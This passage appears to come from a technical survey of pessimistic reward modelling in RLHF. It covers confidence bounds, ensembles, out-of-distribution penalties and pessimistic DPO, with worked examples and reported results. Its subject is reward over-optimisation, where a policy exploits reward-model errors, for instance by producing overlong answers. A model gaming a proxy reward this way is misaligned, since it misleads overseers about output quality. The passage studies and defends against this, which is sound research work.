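To prove the general guarantee, suppose C contains the true weights and ignore the KL penalty. Let π̂ be the policy chosen by the pessimistic rule and π* the best policy. The true gain of π̂ is at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of π* because the rule maximises the lower bound. The true gain of π* exceeds its own lower bound by at most 2√q standard errors of the gain of π*, so π̂ falls short of π* by at most that amount.

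This condition on data coverage requires the comparisons to estimate the difference between the best policy and the reference precisely, but not to cover any other policy. Maximising the plain estimate lacks this guarantee because it can select any policy whose gain is overestimated. The same argument applies with any other policy in place of π*, so even if the data don't cover π*, the pessimistic choice is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any well-covered policy. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, no method can achieve a better worst-case guarantee under this kind of coverage.

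The condition can fail if the reference is poorly chosen. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, which is B's in their own example. With B as the reference, A's gain is the well-tested second weight, while D's gain also includes the first weight. Once there are enough comparisons, the pessimistic rule returns A and loses a full point, whichever of B and C won their single comparison. The theorem still holds, but its bound doesn't shrink, because one comparison doesn't cover the difference between D and B.

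The theorem also doesn't supply a practical size for the penalty. Its confidence region treats every comparison as if it were as uninformative as the most lopsided one possible. If reward differences can reach 5, it uses 0.0066 for p(1 − p) in every comparison, although the value for an even one is 0.25. For nonlinear rewards, the error bound includes a term that more data doesn't remove.

### How strong the penalty should be

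Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from the KL coefficient β. They start with a probability distribution p for the reward of each response. An imagined adversary replaces p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The adversary's best choice gives each response an effective reward of

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

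where the average is over p. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the effective reward is

μ − σ²/(2β).

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy and also makes the penalty larger. With β at 0.5, the accurate 300-word draft in the first table scores 1.42 and the half-correct 700-word draft scores 1.39. With β at 1, they score 1.45 and 1.92, so the longer draft ranks higher.

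The general formula includes three older rules for combining an ensemble of reward models. It approaches the members' average score as β grows and the lowest member's score as β approaches zero. When the scores are normally distributed, it gives the average minus a multiple of the variance, a multiple that developers had previously tuned by hand.

Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and their coefficient depends on several assumptions. For simplicity, they use the same β for the adversary and the policy, though they note that the two play different roles and needn't be equal. They also assume that the variance measures real uncertainty, but an ensemble of five estimates even its own variance with a relative error of about 71%. The normal approximation can also be badly wrong. If eight of ten members score a response at 2 and two score it at −1, the variance is 1.44. With β at 0.25,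 the normal formula gives −1.48, which is lower than any member's score, while the exact formula gives −0.60.

Subtracting the uncertainty term is also a choice, made to protect against a bad case. The same paper shows that treating exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal, and averaging over the uncertainty in r, gives μ + σ²/(2β), which increases with uncertainty.

The formula uses the variance of each response's score, so it needs the same correction for a reference as the other bounds. It also lets the adversary choose different weights for each response. In the likelihood-region version, one set of weights must apply to all prompts, so weights that lower the reward on one prompt may raise it on another. The average of the separate worst cases is never higher than the worst case of the average, so penalising each response separately is at least as cautious for the same region.

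### What ensembles achieved

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran the first systematic test of pessimism with language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people, but flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same data and differing only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the examples. They optimised the policy against the members' average reward, their minimum reward, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

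In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500 and 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules beat the average result of a single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the reward's zero is set, so the shapes of the curves are better evidence. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell when the policy optimised the average, but not when it optimised the minimum or the variance-penalised score. The advantage remained with larger reward models and more data.

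In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't stop it alone. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping over-optimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues then tested ensembles on a wider range of tasks. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and both did better than single models. But some forms of over-optimisation persisted even in the better ensembles, because every member made the same mistake.

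Errors that members share can make a lower bound fail more often than expected. Suppose each of five members has an error with standard deviation 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.8. The error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.92, only slightly less than that of a single member. But the standard deviation across the members is typically only 0.45. A lower bound set two of those standard deviations below the average holds about 84% of the time, rather than the 98% the developer would expect. Adding more members improves the estimate of the spread but doesn't remove the shared error.

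*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why even plain averaging can help. It bounds the difference in expected reward between two optimised policies by the distance between the reward functions that produced them, measured on the reference model's responses. Averaging several training runs brings the proxy closer to the true reward by cancelling errors that the runs don't share. If the ensemble uses the minimum instead, one badly fitted member can give a good response a low score. Hahami and colleagues give this as the reason the minimum sometimes does worse than the average in small or highly correlated ensembles.

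### Penalising unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoid training several reward models. They take the first ten layers of one reward model, freeze them, and train a second network to predict those layers' output on ordinary responses from the language model. Training requires prompts but no human labels. The second network should predict poorly on responses unlike those it has seen, so best-of-N selects the response with the highest value of

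reward − λ × squared prediction error.

The method reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for visiting states it predicts poorly. It applies a penalty instead of a reward, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

The accompanying theorem assumes that responses have normally distributed features and that the true reward depends only on features in a small subspace. The proxy has the right weights inside that subspace and arbitrary weights outside it. The second network trains only on responses inside the subspace, so its error measures how far a new response lies outside it. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised choice achieves nearly all the possible gain as N grows without limit, while ordinary best-of-N always loses a fixed share of it.

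At realistic values of N, the result depends on the number of untested directions. In the earlier example, where the true weights and the errors both have length 1, the best possible gain for N = 1,000 is 3.2, and ordinary best-of-N gains 2.3. Subtracting the distance outside the subspace raises the gain to about 3.0 if there is one untested direction, but lowers it to about 2.0 if there are 4,000, all equally variable. With that many, every response lies about equally far outside the subspace, and the small differences in distance only add noise.

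The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and problems with checkable answers. The second network trained only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
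| Reward only | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced over-optimisation on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, however, the best rule made no use of the reward model and picked the most ordinary-looking response. Using a lower bound does not correct a reward that is mostly wrong about which answers are better.

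Part of the benefit may come from formatting. The prompts required a particular format for the final answer, and Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems the penalty filters out responses that ignore it. The prediction error also isn't a standard error. A larger second network predicted the frozen layers better than a smaller one (a loss of 0.127 against 0.242), but its selection accuracy at N = 512 was lower (80.2% against 82.2%) because it also predicted them too well for unusual responses.

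*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies a related penalty during reinforcement learning. Its reward model compresses each response into a short list of numbers intended to keep only what matters for preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were outliers in this representation. The penalty is based on the Mahalanobis distance, √(cᵀΣ⁻¹c), where c is a response's list of numbers minus the average list for ordinary responses, and Σ is the covariance of these numbers across ordinary responses.

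Miao and colleagues show that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the compressed representation. In the linear case, suppose both responses in each training pair come from the reference policy, so that their feature differences have covariance 2Σ. With n comparisons and roughly constant p(1 − p), the information matrix H is about 2np(1 − p)Σ. The standard error of a response's gain over the average is then about its Mahalanobis distance divided by √(2np(1 − p)), so more unusual responses have more uncertain gains. This may not hold if people compared responses from other models, because a response could then be unusual for the reference policy but have a small standard error, or be typical but have a large one.

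### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a policy to comparisons in one step. The optimal KL-penalised policy satisfies r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry likelihood cancels the constant and leaves a training objective in which π is the only unknown. DPO still has an implicit reward, so it can over-optimise.

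*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) makes DPO pessimistic with an ensemble. The method divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each. It then takes the lowest probability any policy gives each response and rescales these minimums to sum to one. The result is the policy that KL-penalised training would find if each response's reward were the lowest of the policies' implicit rewards for it.

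Suppose one policy gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The minimums for each answer are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Adding up the minimums over all possible texts is impossible, so the method draws an answer from one policy and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's own probability. It accepts half the draws in this example, and fewer when the policies disagree more. The full method first subtracts each policy's average implicit reward on other responses to the prompt, which removes the arbitrary constants.

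Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case where each prompt-response pair has its own score. Like the theorem for pessimistic reward models, the guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO have similar guarantees for more general models, but one assumes that the compared responses came from the reference policy, and another requires access to a policy that the data cover well. Those conditions often fail because public datasets such as UltraFeedback include responses from proprietary models. Barla and colleagues' method improved on DPO in tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion.

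Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution at this stage can backfire. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model by DPO with three values of β, then continued with reinforcement learning against an ensemble of reward models. Their measure of over-optimisation rose with β, from 31 to 43 to 146. This is weak evidence, because three results fall in a given order by chance one time in six. The measure also counts only periods when the rescaled proxy reward exceeded the rescaled accuracy, and the gap was negative most of the time. For the smallest β the gap reached −3 million, which suggests that the rescaling divided by a starting accuracy of zero. The experiment didn't test a confidence bound, because a larger β keeps a policy closer to its starting point even where the comparisons support moving.

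### When the model has the wrong shape

A confidence bound accounts only for reward functions the model can represent. In the earlier example, where people liked longer answers only up to 500 words, a linear model fitted the comparisons perfectly because all the compared answers were shorter than that. With 100 comparisons and the usual 1.96 standard errors, the lower bound for λ is 0.09 per hundred words. Because this is positive, the lower bound on the gain rises with every extra word. Pessimistic best-of-N therefore returns the same overlong answers as ordinary best-of-N, and more comparisons of short answers would only tighten the bound.

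A more flexible reward model can keep the pessimistic policy within the tested range, because its confidence interval for very long answers is unbounded. Penalties on unusual responses offer some of the same protection and don't require us to specify how the reward might change, since a 700-word answer is unusual whatever its effect on people. However, they also discourage unusual answers that are better.

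### The price of caution

Pessimism sacrifices some of the possible improvement when the estimate is right. Suppose the reference policy's answers vary in length with a standard deviation of 100 words, their accuracy is fixed, and β is 0.5. Training on the estimated λ of 0.49 lengthens the average answer by 98 words, while training on the lower bound of 0.09 lengthens it by 17. If λ is 0.49, the policy trained on the lower bound achieves only 32% of the possible improvement in reward minus KL penalty. Subtracting one standard error instead of 1.96 would achieve 82%. If people don't care about length, the policy trained on the estimate incurs a KL penalty of 0.24 with no gain in reward, while the one trained on the lower bound of 0.09 incurs a penalty of less than 0.01.

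The joint cut-off makes the bound much more conservative in large models. With 4,096 features, it subtracts 65 standard errors. In the earlier example with 62,000 comparisons and true weights of length 1, moving one standard deviation along the fitted weights has a predicted gain of 1.09 and a true gain of 0.92, but a guaranteed gain of only 0.65.

In that example, the data cover every direction equally well, so pessimism shortens the policy's move without changing its direction. Pessimism changes the direction only when the data support some improvements better than others. It helps a developer more when the data are uneven, with many comparisons about accuracy and few about length, for example, than when they are sparse everywhere.

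A developer with a trustworthy prior needs pessimism less, because the posterior mean already shrinks poorly tested weights. Pessimism lowers expected reward in exchange for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior. That trade makes more sense when a bad response would do lasting harm than when a user can ask again.
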